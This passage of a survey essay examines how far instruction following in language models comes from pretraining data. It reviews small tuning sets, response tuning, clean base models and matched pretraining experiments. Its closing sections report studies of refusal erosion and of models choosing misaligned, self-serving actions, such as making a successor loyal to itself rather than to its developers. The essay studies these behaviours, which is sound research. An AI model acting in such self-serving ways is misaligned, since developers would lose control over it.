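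The small tuning sets still helped. When Ye and colleagues tuned the same Instruct model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5 to 6.5. The abstract's "from 6.5% to 57.1%" therefore compares two tuned models, not one model before and after tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues got 36.7 from 1,000 randomly chosen questions and 50.0 from their selected ones, although AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems. LIMO's solutions came partly from DeepSeek-R1 and s1's from Gemini, so both sets included examples of a strong reasoning model working through problems. About a thousand such examples can greatly improve a chat model that is already good at mathematics, but neither study tests whether they would do the same for a model trained only on ordinary text.

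### Contamination or fit to the task

Several teams found that reinforcement learning makes Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards are random or go to wrong answers, whereas Llama models don't improve. One proposed explanation is test-set contamination. If a model has memorised the benchmark's answers, almost any further training might make it more likely to produce them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that Qwen2.5-7B had probably seen some of the tests. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed 21.2% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, Qwen completed 33.7% and Llama completed none.

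They argue that contamination isn't the cause, however. In their view, useless rewards work when a model is already well suited to the task, which they measure by how often it finds a correct answer in $k$ attempts. If a model answers a question $n$ times and gets $c$ answers right, they estimate this chance as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all questions. A model can have a high pass@$k$ and still do poorly on a single attempt, and training then has something to bring out.

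Their main evidence comes from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to need little prior knowledge. On its "Operation" tasks, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any question from memory, yet both had a high pass@$k$. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2. On the "Puzzle" tasks, where both models had a low pass@$k$, random rewards had almost no effect on either, while correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 0.8 to 16.8.

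This is a good argument against contamination as a necessary condition, but it doesn't address instruction data. Removing every test question from Qwen2.5's pretraining data would have left the synthetic question-and-answer pairs in place. If those pairs made the model good at solving problems on request, its pass@$k$ would be high. Fit to the task is therefore compatible with the explanation from pretraining data. It is a property of the finished base model, which a model could have acquired from such pairs or from ordinary mathematical text, and a high pass@$k$ doesn't establish which.

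The comparison is also hard to interpret because it sets a base Qwen2.5 model against a Llama chat model, whose good fit to the Operation tasks may come from its tuning. Tuning both models equally before comparing them would solve part of this problem, but finding the source of Qwen2.5's fit would still require a version pretrained without the pairs.

Recovery may also account for part of the gains from useless rewards. Wu and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B a starting score of 40.8 on MATH500. Zeng and colleagues, testing the same base model on the same benchmark, got 64.6. Against the lower figure, several results look impressive:

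| Training of Qwen2.5-7B in *Mirage or Method?* | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8 |
| Reward for format only | 55.3 |
| Reward for incorrect answers | 57.0 |
| Random reward | 57.5 |
| Correct reward, one selected training example | 65.2 |
| Correct reward, full training set | 71.0 |

Compared with a starting score of 64.6, only training on the full set with correct rewards shows a clear improvement. Training on a single example, which many people took as evidence that reinforcement learning needs little data, brought the model to about the score Zeng and colleagues measured before any training. Recovery can't explain all the gains, since the two teams' starting scores on AMC23 nearly agree, at 31.0 and 30.0, and random rewards raised that score to 45.7. However, AMC23 has fewer than 50 problems, so the gain there comes from only a handful of them.

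## OLMo and Llama 2: instruction following from incomplete tuning

LIMO and s1 both started from a model that Alibaba had already tuned on more than a million examples. Hewitt and colleagues chose their starting models more carefully. Because pretraining data can contain instruction data, they ran their main experiments on two base models with different histories, Llama-2-7B and Ai2's OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They tuned both in ways that leave out much of what instruction tuning normally supplies.

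### What the two models had read

Llama-2-7B is the stronger model, but Meta gave no guarantee that it had kept instruction data out of pretraining. For OLMo, Hewitt and colleagues cite a public GitHub exchange as evidence that Ai2 did not intentionally include any. The date in the model's name matters because two months later Ai2 released a version trained on Dolma 1.7, a corpus that includes Flan (*OLMo 1.7–7B*, 2024).

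According to *OLMo* (2024), the February models were also trained on Dolma, but on an earlier version. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) list the sources of the dataset's three trillion tokens. About 80% come from web pages, and the rest come from code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia. None of these sources is an instruction dataset.

The dates are less reassuring, because some of the data was collected after ChatGPT's release. The web pages come from 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, the last of them labelled 2023-06, for the sixth week of 2023. Common Crawl's *January/February 2023 crawl archive now available* (2023) dates that crawl to 26 January–9 February, about two months after the release. The Reddit posts run until March 2023. Llama 2's pretraining data ends earlier, in September 2022.

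| Base model | Planned instruction data | Leaked ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unknown | Unlikely, because the data ends before ChatGPT's release |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | None that Ai2 intended | Possible, because the data runs into early 2023 |

The two models are more useful together than either is alone. A result that depended on planned instruction data should not appear in OLMo, and one that depended on leaked ChatGPT answers should not appear in Llama 2. A result that appears in both needs either two separate explanations or one that involves neither kind of data.

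OLMo's corpus probably contains little leaked text, but the amount may not be negligible. If the 25 snapshots contributed equally, the last one supplied about 90 billion tokens. If even 0.1% of those were chatbot answers, they would total over a hundred times the size of LIMA's tuning set.

Instruction data that was "not intentionally included" could also still be in the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues found complete copies of six benchmark datasets in Dolma, and more than 90% of several others, including HumanEval. Many came in with the code, because people upload such datasets to GitHub. Instruction datasets could have arrived the same way, although the team removed JSON and CSV files, which often hold such datasets.

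Soldaini and colleagues treated every Reddit post and comment as a separate document because this gave better models than keeping threads together. This separated questions from their answers, which reduced the amount of instruction data from forums. Ordinary crawled forum pages still keep them together, so both OLMo and Llama 2 had plenty of human questions and answers to learn from.

### Tuning on answers without the requests

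In their first experiment, which they call *response tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues took the LIMA examples and deleted the requests. With $k$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and an empty string $\varnothing$ where each request used to be, the model learns by lowering

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_\theta(r_i \mid \varnothing).$$

The chat layout stays the same, with a user tag, an empty space, an assistant tag, and the response. The model trains on 1,030 good responses without the instructions they answer.

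For comparison, the team also tuned a copy of the same base model on the full LIMA pairs. Both versions then answered the requests in AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, with a correction for length. A 50% win rate would mean the two versions were equally good.

| Base model | Win rate before tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
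| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% | 43.7% |

So the requests did help, but most of the improvement came without them. The two models are also strikingly close, given how differently their developers put together the pretraining data.

Some responses might still have contained the deleted requests, since people often begin an answer by restating the question. GPT-4 found this in 99 of the 1,030 responses and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, almost the same as before. The team also replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the layout with the letters A and B, in case the words alone were prompting the model to act like an assistant. Llama 2's win rate fell only slightly, to 41.8%.

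A simple identity suggests why response tuning can work:

$$p_\theta(r \mid q) = p_\theta(r \mid \varnothing) \times \frac{p_\theta(r \mid q)}{p_\theta(r \mid \varnothing)}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this response without a request, and the second is how much the request $q$ raises or lowers that probability. Response tuning trains only the first factor. If the second stays roughly as it was after pretraining, making helpful answers more likely in general will also make the right answer more likely after each request.

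### Ranking the right response above a wrong one

Hewitt and colleagues tested more directly whether base models already connect requests with their responses. They drew two pairs at random from Alpaca's machine-generated examples, $(q, r)$ and $(q', r')$, and checked whether

$$p_\theta(r \mid q) > p_\theta(r' \mid q).$$

Suppose $q$ is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and $r$ is a recipe. In the other pair, the request is for an explanation of photosynthesis, and $r'$ is an explanation about as long as the recipe. After the tiramisu request, a base model might assign the recipe a log-probability of $-90$ and the explanation $-140$ (the numbers are invented). The recipe ranks higher, so the model passes. But it might also assign $-12$ to "Give me a recipe for cake", in which case it would write that request instead of either response. A model can therefore pass the test and still not follow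 instructions.

| Model | Before tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

A model that ignored the request would pass half the time. Both base models do much better, and tuning them on LIMA did not improve their scores. The ability to tell which of two responses goes with a request therefore doesn't come from instruction tuning.

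That ability may be little more than keeping to the topic, however. A page that mentions tiramisu is likely to mention mascarpone soon afterwards, whether or not it is answering a question, so a model trained only on encyclopedia articles could pass many of these comparisons. A harder test would compare the recipe with a paragraph on the history of tiramisu, which is on topic but isn't what the user asked for.

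The test may also underrate the models in some cases. It compares the probabilities of whole responses, and longer texts usually have lower probabilities. A one-line answer to the wrong request can therefore be assigned a higher probability than a detailed answer to the right one.

### Tuning on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. To test whether that range was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the two base models on one kind of task at a time. They used 374 short programming requests with Python solutions, 1,000 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 571 poems paired with requests that named their titles, 1,000 recipes, and 1,000 chess games. They again compared each model with a copy tuned on LIMA.

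| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Arithmetic | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every task except chess taught the models something about following instructions in general. When the team asked how US states got their names, a recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as all the recipes in its tuning data did, but then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The arithmetic-tuned model used GSM8K's style for requests that resembled GSM8K problems. It answered most other requests fairly normally, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how GSM8K marks a final result.

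The chess-tuned models nearly always replied with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games start in so few ways that the model becomes very sure of the first tokens. Another possible reason is that the chess inputs are the two players' ratings, not requests. The other four datasets pair a question, an instruction or the name of a dish with the requested text, so a model trained on them still sees examples of responding to the user's part of the text and then stopping.

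Single-task tuning pairs requests with responses but covers few kinds of answer, while response tuning covers many kinds without linking them to requests. Response tuning worked better, which suggests that these models had less to learn about matching an answer to a request than about what a helpful answer looks like. The datasets also differ in size and style, so the comparison is rough.

### Three rules written by hand

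Lin and colleagues found high token-by-token agreement between Llama 2's base and chat versions. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the difference between them simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very hard to work out which moves to change, and how.

They looked for more direct evidence by writing the difference themselves. Their adapter gives each possible next token $w$ a score $s(w, x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and multiplies the base model's probabilities accordingly:

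$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{s(w,x)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Three rules set the scores:

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily with length, from 0 at the start to 15 at 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. "I", "We", "should" and characters from the chat layout become less likely, while line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks become more likely.
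3. Any token that has already appeared gets a penalty of 1.5, which cuts its probability to roughly a fifth before the rescaling.

With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its LIMA-tuned copy, about as often as it did after the best single-task tuning. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%.

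The rules contain no information about recipes, states or anything else a user might ask about, so the content of the answers must come from the base model. But they contain a good deal of human knowledge about how base models go wrong, because the team adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 requests. For instance, the team made "I" and "should" less likely after finding that the base model used such words to refuse requests by mistake. In the published code, the third rule also penalises words from the request, which makes it harder for the model to repeat the question.

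The adapted model was not a good assistant. Hewitt and colleagues print three of its answers and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### What these results say about pretraining

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that much of the mapping from request to answer existed before tuning. Response tuning provides no requests, single-task tuning provides almost no requests of the relevant kinds, and the rules provide no examples. With each method, the models still answered requests unrelated to the tuning.

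The results also fit poorly with the idea that planned instruction data or leaked ChatGPT answers were essential. OLMo and Llama 2 responded to incomplete tuning in much the same way, but neither source is likely to have supplied both models. The simplest common explanation is that both were trained on large amounts of text that included pages where people answer each other's questions. It is still possible that undisclosed instruction data explains Llama 2's results and leaked answers explain OLMo's. In the notation used earlier, the experiments support the claim about $G + I_{\text{human}}$, but they don't test $G$ alone.

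Xie, Syu and Lee's *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) shows why leaked text remains a concern. They cut 80,000 web texts off partway, had GPT-4 Turbo write the rest, and tuned Llama-2-7B on the results, which contained no requests. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, rose from 3.88 to 5.12. When they tuned it on the original human-written texts instead, it scored 3.82.

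GPT-4 may prefer text that resembles its own, but Mistral-7B also improved after tuning on 10,000 continuations by various Claude models, from 3.73 to between 6.45 and 6.87. Text written by a chatbot can apparently help bring out instruction following even without accompanying requests. If so, generated articles in a web crawl may matter more than their form suggests. But LIMA's mostly human-written responses also worked without requests, so the text needn't come from a chatbot. It may be enough that the text consists of answers rather than articles.

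The win rates also need some caution. The opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, so a 43% win rate means coming close to a fairly weak assistant. AlpacaEval doesn't test long conversations, where LIMA itself struggled. And the study provides little evidence about larger models, which might need less tuning or might have learned different things from the same text.

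### Trinity Large TrueBase

Since these experiments, a few developers have released base models meant to be cleaner than usual. The largest is TrueBase, an early checkpoint of Trinity Large. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, recommends the model for studying what large models learn from pretraining data alone. TrueBase already solves 80% of GSM8K's problems when given eight worked examples.

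The training data doesn't quite match Arcee AI's description of TrueBase as free of instruction data. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), about 6.5 trillion of the mix's 20 trillion tokens are synthetic rewrites of web pages, and one rewriting method turned pages into question-and-answer pairs. TrueBase comes from the first of three training phases. All three used the same mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later phases, so TrueBase very probably trained on such pairs.

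If the rewritten pages were spread evenly over the mix, TrueBase was trained on a little over 3 trillion tokens of them. If only 1% of those tokens were in question-and-answer form, they would total about 32 billion, slightly more than all the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Arcee AI presumably means that it left out instruction *datasets* and chat formatting, which is a reasonable use of the term. But TrueBase is unsuitable for a researcher who wants a model that has learned to answer only from human writing.

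TrueBase also hasn't yet been used to test small tuning sets. Arcee AI's chat model, Trinity-Large-Preview, had what the company calls "a particularly light post-training", but it was built from the full run, not from TrueBase.

### talkie, a model of text from before 1931

A more radical way to exclude chatbot text from pretraining is to use only old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

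Some later text entered the corpus through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books, and the anachronism filter missed part of it. The model can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This leakage is a problem for historical experiments, but it is very different from having years of ChatGPT answers in the corpus. The team also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages tended to insert modern facts, which would have been another way for model-written text to enter the corpus.

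Levine and colleagues avoided existing instruction datasets because these would have given talkie modern knowledge and modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. They made it converse in three steps:

1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books into pairs of requests and responses, and tuned the base model on them in a simple chat format.
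2. They wrote synthetic requests, had talkie answer them, and trained it to prefer the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher.
3. They tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the second step, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The first step, the only one that didn't use a modern assistant, had evidently not been enough to make talkie a good assistant. This is weak evidence that chatbot text in pretraining makes tuning easier, because talkie had other disadvantages. Much of its corpus is scanned text full of errors, and in the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

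We can't conclude from the finished chat model that old text and a few examples are enough, because Claude shaped the second and third steps. Levine and colleagues make the same point and report that an earlier version was "speaking in listicles" after the second step. Even the base model was trained on some instructions written by people, since cookbooks and letter-writing guides existed long before 1931. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' page of downloadable models, also offers a second base model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on the modern web corpus FineWeb. Tuning both base models on only the historical pairs would be a fairer comparison, though FineWeb differs from the old corpus in many ways besides its chatbot text.

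Another of the team's experiments raises a problem for the argument from small tuning sets. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs as examples in the prompt and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share of the problems, even though Python appeared some sixty years after their corpus ends. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one, the model reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. A few examples can thus teach a model a simple pattern that was not in its pretraining data, so the success of a small tuning set doesn't by itself prove that the model had already learned the behaviour in pretraining.

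## Experiments that vary the instruction data in pretraining

Nearly all the models compared so far differ in several ways at once. Matched runs, in which researchers train the same model twice and change only one part of the data, are better evidence of cause. In the notation used earlier, they measure the gap

$$D(S) = A(G+I,\; S) - A(G,\; S).$$

$D(\varnothing)$ is the effect of the instruction data $I$ on the base model with no tuning. The argument from small tuning sets depends on $D(S)$, where $S$ has about a thousand examples. Most published experiments either measure $D(\varnothing)$ or use a tuning set hundreds of times larger.

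### Benchmark scores before tuning

Li and colleagues at the Chinese video company Bilibili ran one of the cleanest comparisons. They took a 1.9-billion-parameter model from just before its learning rate began to fall and finished its training twice, for 50,000 steps each time. Both runs used natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias. The only difference was that one mix also contained 7% instruction data, about 14 billion tokens at the main run's batch size.

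| Test | Natural text | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The 17-point gain on ARC-Challenge probably reflects practice with exam questions more than new knowledge of science. Only the HellaSwag score fell, and HellaSwag is the benchmark closest to plain text continuation. But of the two full models that Li and colleagues released, the one trained with instruction data scored higher on HellaSwag, at 80.69 against 62.63. The released pair must differ from the experimental pair in its data or scoring as well as in its longer final phase, so the sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain.

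Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, removed a much larger component. Their corpus of 211 billion tokens contains instruction datasets, reasoning data and mathematics alongside web pages and curated sources. They trained one model on the full mix and another without those three kinds of data, each on 100 billion tokens. Removing the data lowered the score on GSM8K from 0.47 to 0.03 and on the programming test MBPP from 0.34 to 0.14. Because they removed mathematics along with the instruction data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction data. Ai2's test for Olmo 3 has the same weakness, since it removed instruction data and reasoning traces together.

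Removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data from the full mix, however, raised the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 0.14 to 0.19. In a separate set of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, the model trained only on C4, a web crawl older than ChatGPT, scored 0.20, and the MixtureVitae model scored 0.19. Scores this low are weak evidence, because a rambling continuation can satisfy a few of the instructions by accident. Still, these models learned to solve problems from a large amount of instruction data but showed no clear sign of learning to obey constraints.

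### Pretraining on nothing but requests and answers

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and replaced the whole pretraining corpus with instruction data. They made it from the documents that an ordinary run would have used:

1. They collected about 21.5 million requests from chat logs, search queries, forums and instruction datasets, and removed harmful ones and those that overlapped with benchmarks.
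2. A small language model turned the requests into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with blanks, as in "Give me a summary of" followed by a blank for the topic.
3. For each document, a search model found six templates that suited the whole text or one part of it.
4. A second language model filled in the blanks and wrote an answer, at least 80% of which had to come directly from the document.
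5. A judge model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those that scored 4 or more.
6. The team kept only as many pairs as fitted into the length of the original document, about three on average.

The last step makes the comparison fair in terms of tokens. Patel and colleagues trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on two collections. They made four passes over the first, which has 23 billion tokens, and one pass over the second, which has 300 billion. They also trained models on other researchers' synthetic versions of the same collections. "Instruction Pre-Training" adds questions and answers after each document, WRAP rephrases web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes several kinds of rewriting. None of the models was tuned.

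| Pretraining data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | Comparisons won by FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 17.8 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 2.8 | – |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| WRAP | 22.8 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Nemotron-CC questions and answers | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
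| Nemotron-CC mix | 24.5 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

MixEval draws on academic benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101 uses realistic requests that a language model grades out of 10. The last column comes from AlpacaEval.

FineInstructions did best on every measure, but some of the gain may come from how its pipeline selects content rather than from the change in the text's form. The pipeline drops page footers and poor passages, discards pairs that the judge rates poorly, and selects content that answers the kinds of things people ask.

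Training on the Nemotron-CC questions and answers gave a higher MixEval score than training on the original documents. On AlpacaEval, however, the model trained on FineInstructions beat the model trained on these questions and answers more often than it beat the one trained on ordinary text. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of such questions, many of which resemble those in academic tests. So a model can train on hundreds of billions of tokens of questions and answers and apparently get no better at everyday requests.

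The models trained on the original documents also responded reasonably well when given the plain labels "Instruction" and "Answer". On the larger collection, they came within 0.4 points of FineInstructions on MT-Bench-101. This fits the view that models learn a good deal about answering from web text, though that text may include leaked chatbot answers. The experiment does not show how much of the difference training on a tuning set would remove.

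### What remains after tuning

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, continued training four base models with one to two billion parameters for 25,000 steps, and varied the share of instruction data from 0% to 100%. The rest of the data was raw English text, Japanese text and code. They then tuned every model on the same million or so examples, three times with different random seeds, and had GPT-4o grade the models' answers to MT-Bench in English and Japanese.

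The scores rose with the share of instruction data both before and after tuning, so a million tuning examples did not make up for the lack of instruction data in the previous stage. Most of the gain came between 0% and 20%, and scores rose little beyond about 80%. Untuned models whose training had continued on raw text alone scored notably badly.

Two of the four starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, may already have been trained on instruction data. The other two had no planned instruction data. Kodama and Oda trained one of these on 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly English web text from FineWeb. They report the greatest benefit for models with long pretraining, which presumably includes this one.

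The experiments also varied the kind of instruction data. For all four models and in both languages, training only on the "general" category, which covers everything except code, mathematics and reasoning, gave worse results than training only on reasoning data. On the English GSM8K, Qwen2.5 scored 0.46 after training on Japanese instruction data alone and 0.35 after English data alone. Much of what the models learned at this stage was therefore how to work through problems, rather than how to sound like an assistant. Later tuning added little to coding ability but continued to improve mathematics and reasoning.

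These results seem to conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that adding FLAN in midtraining made no difference to the loss on LIMA, but the experiments used different amounts of instruction data. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, FLAN's academic tasks made up only about 2 billion of 128 billion tokens. FLAN also made practically no difference when the team tuned the billion-parameter model on code, mathematics problems or science questions. Data in the same subject as the tuning set helped much more. Mixing in code lowered the loss on held-out Python after tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and mixing in mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Even on LIMA, mathematics lowered the loss slightly more than FLAN did.

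Liu and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much closer a midtraining mix $M$ is to the tuning data $T$ than the ordinary web text is:

$$\mathrm{PA}(M \to T) = \mathrm{prox}(M, T) - \mathrm{prox}(\text{C4}, T).$$

Here prox compares how often each token occurs in the two datasets. Mixes with higher prox generally gave larger gains, with a correlation of 0.87 in the smallest model. Prox ignores word order, so it can't be used to tell whether a text pairs requests with responses. It is better suited to explaining why code data helps with code tasks than to predicting whether a model will behave as an assistant.

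Timing mattered as well, at least for code. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters and began adding code after 12 to 105 billion tokens, at shares from 10% to 80%. Starting early with 80% code gave the best result, but starting with the same share at 105 billion tokens did much worse than 10%. Increasing the share did not make up for a late start. A run with 10% code from 42 billion tokens did better than one with 30% from 84 billion, although the second run included more code in total.

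Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had become less able to adapt. The learning rate was also falling throughout training. Ai2 raised it again before Olmo 3's midtraining, so a late start may have done less harm there. Mixing in code also worked better than switching to code alone late in training. For the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on Python was 2.134 with 20% code and 2.219 after the switch. Liu and colleagues did not vary the timing of the instruction data.

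### Differences that equal scores can hide

Two models with equal loss after tuning can still differ. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of C4. In some runs, they mixed part of the later tuning data into pretraining. They then tuned each model until its loss stopped improving, and tuned it again on a different subject to see how much it forgot.

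In the most controlled version, the first tuning set was text about music and the second was text about chemistry. Right after the music tuning, models had nearly the same loss on held-out music text regardless of how much music text they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry tuning, models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less. Feng and colleagues also used FLAN as the first tuning set, and seeing it in pretraining again gave a better balance between remembering the old task and learning the new one. The pattern was similar in models with a billion parameters.

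In another experiment, each model read the music data exactly once, split between pretraining and tuning in different proportions. Saving all of it for tuning gave the lowest loss immediately after tuning, but putting some of it in pretraining gave the lowest loss after the chemistry stage, so the benefit did not come only from seeing the data more often.

A simplified version of their mathematical model suggests a reason. Suppose a two-layer network represents some feature with strength $ab$, where $a$ is a weight in one layer and $b$ a weight in the other, and the tuning task needs strength $\beta$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-\beta)^2$, with gradients

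$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (ab-\beta)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = (ab-\beta)\,a.$$

If pretraining leaves both weights at zero, both gradients are zero and tuning can't create the feature. The network then has to alter features that other tasks also use, and later training on those tasks undoes the change. A small amount of early exposure can give the network a separate feature, which later training doesn't change. Real networks aren't linear and rarely have weights at exactly zero, so this illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show that it operates in a chatbot.

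Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a hidden difference of this kind in refusals and called it a "pretraining imprint". They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens and trained six branches of it, each on 500 million more tokens of one kind: educational web pages, differently filtered web pages, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, texts about how AI should behave, or safety texts. The safety texts contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

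Every branch then had the same two tuning stages. The first was instruction tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. After it, the six branches were within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general ability. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It used 60,000 pairs that mostly concerned helpfulness, and all the branches began to refuse fewer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues call the drop "refusal erosion",

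$$E = R_{\text{after instruction tuning}} - R_{\text{after DPO}},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The table gives the drop for two of the branches, in percentage points.

| Test of harmful requests | Educational web pages | Safety texts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| **Average** | **32.2** | **24.0** |

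The two branches therefore differed even though their scores were equal after the first tuning stage. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also revealed the difference. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

Both the content of the texts and their order in training affected the results. The texts about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety texts but gave no consistent protection, which is evidence against the explanation that models simply copy stock phrases. Lu and colleagues also trained two models on both safety texts and web pages. The model trained on the safety texts last lost 34.8 points on XSTest-unsafe, while the one trained on them first lost 50.7 points.

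The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so the protection isn't entirely desirable. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were. The protection also shrank as the final window became a smaller share of training, averaging 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A few hundred million tokens of safety text might therefore have little effect on a model trained on as much data as Olmo 3. The instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining is a larger share, at nearly 0.5% of all tokens, but nobody has tested whether it has a similar effect.

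*OctoThinker* (2025) compared midtraining mixes of web text and worked solutions that either included 1% instruction data or had none. The benefit of the instruction data appeared only after 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so a test of the models straight after midtraining might well have missed it.

### Text about AI systems

Some assistant traits could also come from text that describes AI without any requests or responses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary data, and another used the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had synthetic documents added, amounting to about 1% of the data. These were texts such as news articles and stories in which AI systems face a dangerous choice, and the AI behaves well in one model's documents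 and badly in the other's.

In the test, each model took the role of an AI assistant and chose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The table shows how often the untuned models chose the misaligned action, the one that served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
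|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The left-hand column is weaker evidence than the right-hand column because Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of its questions, which is close to teaching the answers. In the right-hand column, the aligned documents also had a large effect, but the misaligned ones had none.

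All four models then received the same tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents. The model with misaligned documents now chose it less often than the ordinary model, though it had chosen it more often before tuning. A base model's behaviour was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour after tuning.

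Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding aligned documents only in midtraining, the last tenth or so of the run, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Even adding them only in a final 1% of training left the tuned model at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Adding the documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 points. The team trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

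In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one version trained on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. The reasoning training covered mathematics, code and related questions, but not safety.

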